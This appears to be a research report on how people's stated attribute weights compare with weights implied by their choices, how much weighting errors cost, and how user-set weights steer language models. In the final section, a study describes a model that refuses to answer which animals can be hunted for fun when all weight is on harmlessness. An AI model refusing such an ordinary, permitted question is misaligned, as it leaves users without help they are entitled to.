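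The researchers checked how often each kind of weight correctly identified the home the person had chosen. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Weights | Choices from the same session | Choices from the other session |
|---|---|---|
| Implied, first session | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Implied, second session | 93.4% | 83.1% |
| Stated, first session | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Stated, second session | 83.0% | 80.8% |

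Within a session, implied weights appear to predict choices about ten percentage points better than stated weights, but the comparison is unfair because the model calculated the implied weights from the same choices it then predicted. If a tired participant misread a 35-minute commute as 25 minutes and picked that home, the model would shift its weights toward the home's other advantages, and predicting the mistaken choice would then count as a success. Stated weights can't adjust to such mistakes because they aren't calculated from the choices.

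Testing the weights on choices from the other session removes this advantage and about four-fifths of the gap. The remaining difference of about two percentage points is statistically significant but small. Changes in people's preferences between sessions can't explain much of the drop in the implied weights' accuracy. If preferences had shifted that much overnight, the stated weights should also have become much worse at predicting choices in the other session, but their accuracy fell by only one or two points.

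The test may still make stated weights look slightly better than they are. Its predictions depend on which level of each attribute a person likes best, such as a large or small lot. This information comes from the utilities fitted to the choices, apparently for both kinds of weight, so the predictions from stated weights also rely partly on the choices.

Stated weights were also more stable across the two sessions, with an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for implied weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer calculated what people would have chosen in the second session if they had followed their first-session utilities perfectly, the correlation for implied weights rose to 0.75. They conclude that the low figure comes mostly from people applying their preferences inconsistently, not from measurement error. This distinction is hard to maintain, though, because if a tenant has a steady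 preference but makes occasional slips, 14 choices are a noisy measure of that preference.

Stability also doesn't show that the weights are accurate. People may repeat their percentages because they remember them from a day or two before, or because they habitually spread numbers in the same way. A tenant who answered 57 and 43 to every question would have perfectly stable weights regardless of what mattered to them.

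Stated weights and weights inferred from choices had an average correlation of about 0.54 in both sessions, which is closer to the highest one could expect than it may seem. In a second study, 825 people made choices about homes, jobs, colleges or dating partners. The researchers simulated a version of each person who followed their stated weights exactly, then estimated implied weights from the simulated choices. Even for these simulated people, whose stated weights were perfectly accurate, the average correlation was only 0.59 to 0.65, compared with 0.48 to 0.51 for the real people.

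The same study also measured how often stated and implied weights predicted different choices, and this measure showed more room for improvement. The predictions differed 14 to 17 per cent of the time for real people, but only 6 to 7 per cent for simulated people. Real people therefore made some errors in describing their choices, or did not always choose by weights.

### People compared with outside observers

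Morris and colleagues tested self-knowledge with far more choices per person. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices, each between two options that differed on nine attributes. The options were rental homes in two of these studies and real films in the third, where people then had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

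The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the standard additive model, and the others involved shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, or noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. The standard model best described the choices of only 40 per cent of participants.

For each person, they then calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine implied ones. These are the averages:

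| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without single-attribute users | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

People who use only one attribute get a perfect correlation just by naming it, and they made up around half of the samples in the studies of homes. Leaving them out lowers the averages only a little. Leaving out the attributes that people said they had ignored also hardly changes the figures. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

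These correlations are not comparable with those Cash and Oppenheimer report. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, so a tenant scores well by knowing that rent matters more to them than noise. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, so participants score well only if those who say they care more about noise than others do actually care more. If nearly everyone cares far more about rent than noise, knowing that is enough to produce a high correlation on the first measure but doesn't help on the second.

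Morris and colleagues recruited another 421 people as observers to test how much the original participants could have worked out from common knowledge or from watching their own behaviour. (The total of 1,144 participants in the five studies includes the observers but not the decision scientists.) Each observer saw all of one earlier participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the original participants'. Observers whose background was similar to the participant's did no better than the rest.

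So people knew something about their weights that a motivated stranger could not infer from the same 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from direct introspection, though they accept that people may have used other private knowledge, such as memories of past choices. However, the observers were people making educated guesses, and a statistical model supplied the correct answers, so the result does not show that self-reports are more accurate than a statistical model.

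The way the researchers collected the stated weights may also have made people's self-knowledge look better. Each person gave every attribute a graded score, ticked the ones that had counted, and named the one that had mattered most. The researchers then combined these answers based on the strategy that best fit the person's choices. Someone who chose by rent alone therefore got credit mainly for naming rent, even if their graded scores suggested that they cared about several attributes. This is a reasonable test, and other methods of analysis gave similar results. But a form that collects only graded scores, as most weighting methods do, might capture less of what people know.

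Here too, high correlations leave room for large errors in trade-off rates. In the studies of homes, stated weights were off by 0.12 or 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a tenant's implied weights on this scale are 0.60 for rent and 0.45 for the commute, which makes a minute worth $10. If the tenant states weights of 0.73 and 0.32 instead, a minute appears to be worth less than $6. If both errors go in the same direction, the rate changes by less than $1.

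### Accurate weights within a fixed range

Neither study changed the range of an attribute and then asked for new weights. Cash and Oppenheimer used the same five levels of each attribute in both sessions, so under the additive model people were right to repeat their first answers, which is an error in the experiments on range because the range changes.

The same person could therefore do well in these studies and badly in the experiments that vary the range. A tenant who correctly reports a weight of 0.57 for rent after one set of choices may report 0.57 again when the range of rents halves and the weight should fall to 0.40.

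A better test would change the range between two sessions and have people both make choices and report their weights in each. Suppose the tenant's choices in the second session implied a weight of 0.40. If the tenant also reported 0.40, that would mean people can track the effect of the range after experiencing it, even if they can't predict it. If the tenant still reported 0.57, that would mean people's apparent self-knowledge depends on the range staying the same.

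Participants in both studies also gave their reports immediately after making the choices, and the instructions asked how they had chosen, not what they thought was important. Someone who sets a weight in advance has no recent choices to look back on. It is encouraging that stated weights predicted choices made a day or two later, but those choices involved the same attributes, ranges and kind of table.

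### Problems with choices as the standard

Implied weights can correct stated weights only if they are accurate themselves. The most obvious source of error is noise in the choices. Apartment C has an overall value of 0.57 and A has 0.50. If the tenant chooses according to the probability formula from the previous section, with each unit of overall value counting as ten units of U, they will pick A over C about a third of the time. A few such mistakes among 14 choices can noticeably change the implied weights.

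The model used to infer weights may also be wrong. If someone chooses by rent alone and accurately gives it a weight of 100 per cent, Cash and Oppenheimer's method still pulls the implied weight down toward the sample average, so the two weights disagree. They think this affected few people, since only 8 per cent of participants gave any attribute more than 70 per cent. They also note that implied weights reproduced more than 90 per cent of choices, but this is weak support for the model because it was fitted to those same choices.

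Some of the shortcuts that Morris and colleagues describe make stated weights harder to evaluate, because people who use them have no fixed rate for trading one attribute against another. A tenant who notes only which of two apartments is cheaper, and not by how much, has no fixed rate of dollars per minute. If this tenant's stated weight stays the same when the range of rents changes, it accurately describes how they choose, though they may be choosing badly.

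Even people who weigh amounts may weigh them differently depending on what else is on offer. Mellers and Cooke (1994) found that a given difference on an attribute has more impact when the options span a narrow range than a wide one. Somerville (2022), in *Range‐Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested this kind of relative thinking against the opposite theory, that a wide range draws attention to an attribute and gives it more weight. His participants saw high- and low-quality versions of several products at varying prices. When a price increase widened the range of prices, people bought more, as relative thinking predicts. Somerville estimates that the average participant would pay around 17 per cent more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

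Suppose that doubling the range of rents from $200 to $400 made the tenant willing to pay 17 per cent more for each minute saved, or $11.70 instead of $10. The full swing in the commute would be worth $351, and the implied weight on rent would rise from 0.40 to 0.53 instead of 0.57, giving a range sensitivity index of 0.71. Implied weights, like stated ones, can therefore adjust too little to the range, as von Nitzsch and Weber found with regression. A stated weight that adjusts too little might be partly an accurate report of choices that do the same.

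The direction of the effect is not settled, because other experiments have found that a wider range increases an attribute's weight when choices are complex. Range also can't explain every effect of the surrounding options. Adding a decoy apartment that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can draw people toward A. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added a further decoy inside the existing range. A theory based on range predicts that this would have no effect, but the favoured option became less popular on average.

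Inferred weights also depend on whether people answer with choices or ratings. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people both choose between apartments and rate them. The attribute people considered more important affected their choices more than their ratings. An analyst could therefore infer two different sets of weights for the same tenant, one from conjoint analysis of the choices and one from regression on the ratings, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

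Asking people directly can give steadier answers than observing their choices. In *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) compared the two methods in 22 studies of goods including apartments and baked goods. Changes in context, such as adding a decoy or delaying when people would receive something, affected people's choices more than the amounts they said they would pay. Some of these context effects have failed to replicate in other studies. Lee and colleagues suggest that a question about money makes people think of market prices, which don't depend on the options in front of them. They predict this advantage only when an attribute is closely tied to market prices, as floor space is. If they are right, a steady answer could reflect what the market charges for an extra room more than what the room is worth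 to the person.

### The missing premise

The argument against stated weights often takes this form:

1. A person's stated weights differ from their implied weights.
2. Therefore, the stated weights are wrong.

A gap between stated weights and weights inferred from choices shows that the stated weights are wrong only if the inferred weights are the person's real weights, or at least closer to them. Comparing the two can't establish this, because it only measures how far apart they are. One could just as logically assume that the stated weights are the real ones and conclude that the person chooses badly. For example, a tenant might say that time at home matters most to them and then keep picking cheap apartments an hour from work. They could be wrong about what they value, or the low rents could have swayed them into choices they later regret.

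The missing premise is reasonable if the weights are meant to predict choices. Later choices are then the right standard, and implied weights do slightly better by it, at least for homes. But if the weights are meant to give people what they will be glad to have, the choices themselves also need to be tested.

Cash and Oppenheimer ran such a test in their third study. People chose one of three songs from a table of attributes such as tempo, danceability and decade, and later listened to all three. Only 40 per cent gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random picks. The test was difficult because the researchers had selected songs that a pilot group liked about equally, but this is still a poor result for choices based on a table. Among people who hadn't chosen their favourite, those whose stated and implied weights were further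 apart tended to lose more enjoyment by their choice. The correlation was weak (0.22), and it doesn't show which set of weights a person should follow when the two disagree.

The evidence on ranges and splitting compares people's statements with each other, so it doesn't depend on the missing premise. It depends instead on the premise that a minute should be worth the same to the tenant whichever apartments are on the list. Most tenants would probably accept that, even if they would defend a gap between what they say and what they choose.

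## How much errors in weights change decisions

A wrong weight can still lead to the right choice. Of the tenant's three apartments, C ($1,250, 15 minutes) beats both A ($1,100, 35 minutes) and B ($1,300, 15 minutes) as long as the weight on rent is below 0.64. The correct weight is 0.57, but a tenant who said 0.30 or 0.60 would still rent C. A tenant who said 0.70 would rent A and be worse off by the equivalent of $50 a month. The harm from a biased weight therefore depends on the options as well as the size of the error.

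### The case for equal weights

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that crude weights often do as well as carefully estimated ones. He was writing about prediction, such as using test scores and college grades to forecast how well a student will do in graduate school. The table shows how closely different predictions correlated with the outcomes in five studies.

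| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
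| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The results for random weights are averages over 10,000 draws per study. The researchers fixed only the direction of each variable, so higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. Random weights matched or beat the judges. Equal weights did better still, and regression beat equal weights only in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients. The studies of students had about 100 cases each, and regression on so few cases partly fits chance patterns in the sample.

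Dawes explains the result by a "flat maximum", a term he credits to von Winterfeldt and Edwards. The curve of result quality plotted against the weights is nearly level around its peak, so weights close to the best ones do almost as well. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, had already called such maxima "inevitably quite flat".

Two formulas that weight the same attributes differently can therefore give similar scores. Suppose one formula is X + 2Y and the other is 2X + Y. If X and Y vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the two scores is:

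(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When X and Y are uncorrelated, the two formulas' scores have a correlation of 0.80, even though one formula gives Y four times as much weight relative to X as the other does. When the correlation between X and Y (r) is 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.93, because an option that does well on X usually does well on Y too. The scores' correlation drops to 0.50 when r is −0.5 and to zero when r is −0.8.

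The argument for equal weights assumes that the attributes are not negatively correlated across the options, that more of each attribute is always better, and that the attributes are on comparable scales. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add raw exam scores in the hundreds to grade averages between 3 and 4, so he first divides each variable by its spread. Equal weights then treat a typical difference in exam scores as worth a typical difference in grades. This sets a specific trade-off rate between the two, which changes if the spread of either variable changes.

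### After the easy options are gone

Someone choosing one option can ignore any dominated option. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Apartment C dominates B, which leaves A and C. Between these two, the tenant can get a lower rent only by accepting a longer commute.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that in almost any real decision, attributes tend to be negatively correlated among the options that remain after dominated ones are removed. Exam scores and college grades are positively correlated across all applicants to a graduate school, but a committee doesn't need help choosing between an applicant who is strong on both and one who is weak on both. The hard cases are applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse. Among the remaining options, a gain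 on one attribute always means a loss on another.

*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) reports an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver. He scored 1,000 options on five attributes with true weights in the ratio 81:49:25:9:1, then scored them again with equal weights. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 across all options, but at only 0.51 among the 100 that were not dominated, where nine of the ten correlations between attributes were negative. Scores from weights of 9:7:5:3:1, which are much less steep but in the right order, correlated with the true scores at 0.97 across all options and 0.96 among the 100.

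Inaccurate weights can also lead to a bad choice even when the scores they produce correlate highly with the true scores. Stillwell and Edwards made up eight cars with random scores on four attributes and removed the four that were dominated. For a buyer whose true weights were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best remaining car was worth 78.7 points. Under equal weights, a different car scored highest, but it was worth only 65.1 points to this buyer, a loss of 17 per cent. The correlation between the true and equally weighted scores of the four cars was still 0.90.

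McClelland therefore proposes a different measure for choices. Take the option that the stated weights select, find its value under the true weights, and divide this by the value of the best option available:

share of attainable value kept = true value of the selected option ÷ true value of the best option

Dawes partly answers this. A graduate school fills many places, so it needs a good ranking of many applicants, which a correlation measures reasonably well. For a tenant choosing one apartment, the share of value kept is more informative.

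### A smooth front and a choice of two

Suppose the options that are not dominated lie on a quarter circle, x² + y² = 1, where x and y are an option's values on two attributes. An option can score 1 on one attribute only by scoring 0 on the other, and the option halfway along scores 0.71 on both. With a weight of w on x and 1 − w on y, the best option has x and y in the same proportion as the weights:

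(x, y) = (w, 1 − w) ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)²)

If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the best option is about (0.97, 0.24), which has a value of 0.825. A person who states weights of 0.65 and 0.35 instead gets the option (0.88, 0.47), which has a true value of 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.47, or 0.799. The person loses only about 3 per cent of the best value, although the stated weights make a unit of x worth 1.9 units of y when it is really worth 4.

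| Stated weights | Selected option | Loss when the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.3% |
| 0.65, 0.35 | (0.88, 0.47) | 3% |
| 0.50, 0.50 | (0.71, 0.71) | 14% |
| 0.20, 0.80 | (0.24, 0.97) | 53% |

This is an example of the flat maximum. On a quarter circle, the share of value kept is the cosine of the angle between the true and stated weights when both are drawn as arrows from the origin. For small angles, the loss grows with the square of the angle, so halving the angle cuts the loss to about a quarter.

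Now suppose only the two ends of the quarter circle, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are available. If the true weights are 0.55 and 0.45, the first option is worth 0.55 and the second 0.45. A person who states the weights as 0.45 and 0.55 chooses the second option and loses 0.10 out of 0.55, or 18 per cent. On the full quarter circle, a person making the same error would lose only 2 per cent, because they would choose an option in the middle that is nearly as good as the best one.

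With two options, whether an error changes the winner matters more than the size of the error. Someone whose true weight on x is 0.8 could state 0.51 and lose nothing, but someone whose true weight is 0.55 loses 18 per cent by stating 0.49. A small error can change the winner only when the options are nearly equal in value, so the loss it causes is limited. In this example, the loss is at most twice the error in the weight.

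These percentages depend on where the scale begins, which here is an imaginary option that is worst on both attributes and has a value of zero. In the choice between two options, the person who loses 18 per cent has picked the worse one. On the quarter circle, the 3 per cent loss is about 4 per cent of the difference between the best and worst options available. Converting the loss into money is often clearer. The two swings together are worth $700 a month to the tenant, so a loss of 0.10 is $70 a month.

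McClelland varies the shape of the front with the equation xᵃ + yᵃ = 1. When a is 8, some option scores 0.92 on both attributes, and equal weights never lose more than about 8 per cent. When a is 1.1, the front is almost a straight line, and the results are much like those for the choice between two options. Equal weights then lose 11 per cent even if the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and up to 47 per cent in other cases. Putting all the weight on the more important attribute instead loses less than 10 per cent whatever the true weights are. McClelland thinks fronts like the quarter circle, where a is 2, are probably the most common in practice. This judgment rests on a few examples, and some decisions, such as choosing among three apartments, don't have a smooth front.

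### One set of bullets, two verdicts

Dawes and McClelland both discuss a Denver police decision about handgun ammunition, which Hammond and Adelman analysed in 1976. The police wanted bullets that stopped an attacker from returning fire, while opponents of the proposed new bullets worried about severe injuries. Since they could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets. The bullet selected using equal weights was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. Dawes considered this a success for equal weights.

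McClelland starts from the same ratings of 80 bullets and finds that only three of them could win under any weights in an additive formula. These are their values, rescaled from 0 to 1:

| Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding severe injury | Wins when the weight on stopping is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | below 0.33 |
| 0.28 | 0.86 | between 0.33 and 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | above 0.54 |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. If someone's true weight on stopping effectiveness is 0.7, the middle bullet is worth 0.45 to them and the last bullet is worth 0.70, so choosing by equal weights loses 35 per cent of the attainable value.

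Both accounts can be right, because one compares the selected bullet with the bullet in use and the other compares it with all the available bullets. The selected bullet was better than the one in use on both criteria, so it was an improvement under any weights. But the best available bullet depended on the weights, so the selected one was not best for everyone. The table also shows that equal weights were close to the point where the result would change. The weight on stopping effectiveness could fall from 0.50 to 0.33 without changing the result, but it could rise only to 0.54.

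### Errors that reverse the order

On the quarter circle, a person who knows which attribute matters more can badly misjudge the size of the weights and still do fairly well. Weights of 0.67 and 0.33 in the right order never lose more than 11 per cent, whatever the true weights, but in the wrong order they can lose 55 per cent. McClelland likewise concludes that inaccurate weights do little harm if their order is correct.

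This gives a rough way to compare the biases in stated weights. The pull toward equal weights makes the weights more similar but does not by itself reverse their order, so the loss it causes on a quarter circle is usually modest. Splitting an attribute can reverse the order of the weights, though a small splitting bias may still cause little loss. For example, the tenant who gave the commute 0.50 instead of 0.43 would lose about 1 per cent.

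Ignoring the range can cause much larger losses. When the range of rents halves, the tenant's weight on rent should fall from 0.57 to 0.40, which puts the commute first. A tenant who keeps the old weights would lose about 6 per cent on a quarter circle. If two attributes are weighted 0.7 and 0.3 and the range of the first shrinks to one-fortieth, as the range of prices did in Monat's car example, keeping the old weights would lose 55 per cent. Monat accepts that adjusting too little often leaves the decision unchanged, but sees a danger when options are close together on a heavily weighted attribute.

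Equal weights are riskier when there are more attributes. If the squares of each option's attribute values add up to one, which gives a quarter circle for two attributes, equal weights can lose up to 29 per cent of the best option's value with two attributes and up to 50 per cent with four. Losses reach these limits only when a single attribute has all the true weight, so ordinary losses are smaller. McClelland cites an analysis by Newman (1976) of 24 cars that the Automobile Club of Southern California had rated on 11 attributes. Equal weights led to a car worth 59 points under the club's own weights, 13 per cent less than the best car's 68.

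Anyone with a list of options can calculate these losses directly. McClelland's procedure is to remove the dominated options, list plausible true weights and the weights people might state, and calculate the share of value kept for each pair of true and stated weights. If the share is high for every pair, asking more careful questions about weights would be a waste of time.

### Using only the order of the weights

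If the order does most of the work, weights calculated from a ranking alone may be good enough.

The best-known formula gives rank-order centroid weights. With n attributes, the weight of the attribute in rank i is:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For four attributes, the first weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 0.52, and the others are 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. These are the averages of all sets of weights that fit the ranking, if every such set is equally likely. Averaging the four most extreme sets gives the same result: all the weight on the first attribute, equal weights on the first two, equal weights on the first three, and equal weights on all four.

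Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three formulas for calculating weights from ranks. They found all three surprisingly good at identifying the best option, with rank-order centroid weights the most accurate. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights* describes the approach they introduced, in which a computer generates "true" weights at random, replaces them with weights calculated from their ranks, and checks how often both sets select the same option.

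The result depends on how the computer generates the true weights. Simulations usually make every set of weights equally likely, and rank-order centroid weights are by construction the average of the sets that fit a given ranking. This gives them an advantage that they would lose if real people's weights were typically flatter or steeper. The simulated ranking is also always correct, while a real person may rank attributes without considering their ranges. The robustness study raises the further objection that a person's real weights are unknown and may not exist.

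*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight rank-based formulas against a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in practice. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average. A formula that sets each weight to 0.716 times the previous one did equally well on three of the four measures of closeness. Rank sum weights, which fall in equal steps, were generally next. With four attributes, all three formulas give more equal weights than the rank-order centroid.

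| Rank | Rank-order centroid | Sum reciprocal | Fixed ratio of 0.716 | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Closeness to elicited weights is weak evidence about which formula leads to better choices. Flatter formulas may match elicited weights better because they are closer to the truth, or because the elicited weights are themselves too flat, as the experiments on the pull toward equality suggest.

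Stillwell and Edwards applied older rank formulas to real decisions. In an evaluation of seven school desegregation plans for Los Angeles, the officials' value tree had 144 attributes at its lowest level. Rank-based weights produced almost the same scores as the full set of elicited weights, and every method, including equal weights, put the same plan first.

Their data on nuclear waste sites only partly support their conclusion that rank weights beat equal weights throughout. The six sites form 15 pairs. Compared with the experts' elicited weights, rank sum weights reversed the order of one pair, equal weights reversed two, and weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on reversed five. Even when the order of the attributes is known, a formula whose weights fall too steeply for the case can do worse than equal weights.

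The tenant has the same problem. Ranking rent above the commute gives rank-order centroid weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which put the value of a minute at only $4.44. These weights select apartment A and cost the tenant $50 a month, while equal weights would have selected C, the right apartment. When two attributes matter almost equally, their order gives very little information about their weights.

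*Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people whose judgments were correct on average but contained random errors. In some conditions, their numerical ratios led to better decisions than their rankings did. The simulation does not show what happens when the numbers are systematically biased, as they are when people ignore ranges.

### Leaving the weights open

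Analysts can instead accept an interval for each weight, such as 0.50 to 0.60 for the tenant's rent, as in preference programming. They then recommend an option only if it wins under every set of weights that fits the intervals. Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, calls such an option the robust option.

Checking this takes little work, even though there are infinitely many admissible weights. The difference in value between two options changes in a straight line as the weights change, so it is smallest at one of the extreme points of the admissible set. For apartments C and A, where w is the weight on rent, the difference is:

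v(C) − v(A) = −0.375w + 0.667(1 − w)

This difference is 0.15 when w is 0.50 and 0.04 when it is 0.60, so C is better throughout the interval. If the tenant had said 0.50 to 0.70, the difference would be −0.06 at the upper end, and neither apartment would be better at every weight in the interval. The analyst could then tell the tenant that the choice depends only on whether the weight on rent is above or below 0.64.

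Robust ordinal regression obtains the admissible weights from judgments about whole options. The tenant might say they would rather pay $1,180 for a 20-minute commute than $1,100 for a 30-minute one. They are then willing to pay $80 to save ten minutes, so a minute is worth at least $8 and the weight on rent is at most 0.625. The analyst keeps every set of weights that fits this judgment, whereas ordinary regression would pick one. A preference that holds for every remaining set is called necessary, and one that holds for at least one set is called possible. Here C is necessarily better than A, but B is only possibly better than A, because B is better only if a minute is worth more than $10.

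This cautious approach may not identify a single best option. Sahlin and colleagues used bounds both on their expert's values and on the probability that the invasive crayfish were still present. They could exclude several drastic measures, such as draining and then dredging the water system, because these were bad across the whole range of assumptions. Which of the remaining measures was best still depended on beliefs about the crayfish. Excluding bad options is still useful, and more honest than using an arbitrary number to choose the best one.

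Rankings and intervals avoid false precision, but they can still contain the other errors in people's answers. When Stillwell and Edwards analysed the nuclear waste sites, they found that the actual sites covered only 22.5 per cent of the scale the experts had used for one attribute. They had to rescale the weights before ranking them, and wrote that only asking people again, with the actual ranges in view, would fully solve the problem. Splitting an attribute can also still increase its total weight. Listing the tenant's train ride and walk separately, in second and third place, raises the commute's total rank-order centroid weight from 0.25 to 0.39.

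An interval can make a biased answer look safe. Suppose the list shrinks to apartments between $1,100 and $1,300, so that the correct weight on rent is 0.40, but the tenant still has the old list in mind and says 0.50 to 0.60. On the new scale, A beats C whenever the weight on rent exceeds 0.47. The analyst would find that A wins throughout the interval and call the result robust, although C is worth $50 a month more to this tenant.

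## How user-set weights act on a language model

The analyst applies a tenant's weights to a list of apartments using a formula that both can read. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no list of options to score, so a developer who wants the user's weights to count has to make them change which tokens come next. Researchers working on this problem usually say "objectives" for what this report calls attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor.

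### Training a model to follow weights in the prompt

The most direct method is to state the weights in words. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. They also add a short description of each attribute and an instruction to favour the higher-weighted attribute when two conflict.

They then train the model to follow the sentence, using a method they call MAESTRO. In each round, the software draws a set of weights, writes them into the prompt and has the model answer a question. Separate models, called reward models, score the answer on each attribute. The software combines these scores into a weighted total, as in the additive value model, and adjusts the model to make answers with a high total more likely. As training goes on, it draws the weights for which the model does worst more often,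 so that the model gets more practice on them.

One test question is which animals someone can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds that the user should check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

Writing percentages into the prompt of a model without this training has much less effect. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of attributes, then changed only the prompt to name a different pair. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as those of a model given the same prompts but not trained on weights. These were small models based on Llama 2, released in 2023, so the result doesn't show how well the largest current chatbots would follow percentages in a prompt.

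### Weights as targets

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a single model that accepts new weights with every question. The weights again go in front of the question, but as tagged numbers instead of a sentence. The main difference is in training, where the paper's method, MOC, maximizes the weighted total but also penalizes the model if its average scores are too far from the weights.

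To make the two comparable, the software rescales each score:

rescaled score = (score − running average) ÷ (2 × running standard deviation) + 1

A weight of 0.7 therefore sets a target 0.6 standard deviations below the running average, and a weight of 0.3 sets a target 1.4 standard deviations below it. The model doesn't settle exactly on these targets, because the rest of the training pushes both scores up. But the weight now partly sets a desired level for a score, as well as how much of one score to trade for the other.

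He and colleagues show why this matters with a simple game in which a simulated fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. When they trained agents on ordinary weighted totals, with weights ranging from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, the agents often neglected one activity for the other. This can be the correct way to maximize a weighted total. If each hour of either activity brings a steady return, the total is highest when the agent spends every hour on the activity with the higher weighted return. With MOC, the mix of wood and fish stayed close to the proportions in the weights.

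"70% wood, 30% fish" can mean that a piece of wood is worth 2.3 fish, in which case gathering only wood may be best, or that wood should make up 70 per cent of the haul. Someone who asks a chatbot to be "70% helpful, 30% brief" could easily mean the second while the system uses the first.

### Applying weights while the model writes

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, leave the model unchanged and apply the weights as it writes. The user describes each attribute in plain words, such as "use concise language", and gives it a weight. Before each token, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token with and without each description. A token that becomes more likely when the description is present gets a positive score on that attribute:

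score of a token on attribute k = β × log (probability with description k ÷ probability without it)

The constant β sets the scale. The software combines the probabilities, with each description's influence depending on its weight. It strengthens the combined effect through small updates before it picks the token.

The user's weights are only a starting point, because the software keeps changing them as the answer grows. It adds up the scores of all the tokens so far, giving a total Sₖ for each attribute, and shifts weight away from attributes that are ahead:

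new wₖ = wₖ exp(−Sₖ/τ) ÷ Σ wⱼ exp(−Sⱼ/τ)

A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the user's. Luo and colleagues set it to 1. If a user gives expertise a weight of 0.7 and accessibility 0.3, and the answer so far has totals of 2 for expertise and 1 for accessibility, the new weights are 0.46 and 0.54. Expertise's one-point lead is enough to give accessibility the larger weight. This keeps the system from neglecting accessibility, but a user who wanted expertise to dominate may get a more balanced answer than they asked for.

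The changing weights made only a small difference in a test with the smallest model. Each answer's lowest attribute score, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 1.87 with them and 1.80 without. That test gave every attribute the same starting weight, so it doesn't show how the changing weights affect a deliberately unequal setting. In a separate test with unequal weights, the full method steered answers between helpfulness and humor better than writing the weights into an ordinary prompt did.

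### Where the test weights came from

All three groups of researchers chose the weights for their tests by rule. No user supplied any of them.

| Research | Weights tested | What scored the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 11 settings in steps of 0.1 for two attributes, 13 settings for three | Reward models |
| He and colleagues | 11 settings in steps of 0.1, plus four random sets | Reward models |
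| Luo and colleagues | Equal weights on four attributes for 945 questions | Language models acting as judges |
| Luo and colleagues | Six settings in steps of 0.2 for helpfulness and humor | Reward models |

An evenly spaced grid of weights is a sensible way to test whether a system responds across the whole range. But a system can follow the weights perfectly even when they misstate what the user wants.

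Some of the measures are also too weak to show whether the system applies the right trade-off rate. He and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation of 1.00 between the weights and the balance of scores. This means that more weight on an attribute always shifted the balance toward it, but the correlation doesn't measure how far. A simpler method that trained a separate model for each of five settings also got 1.00.

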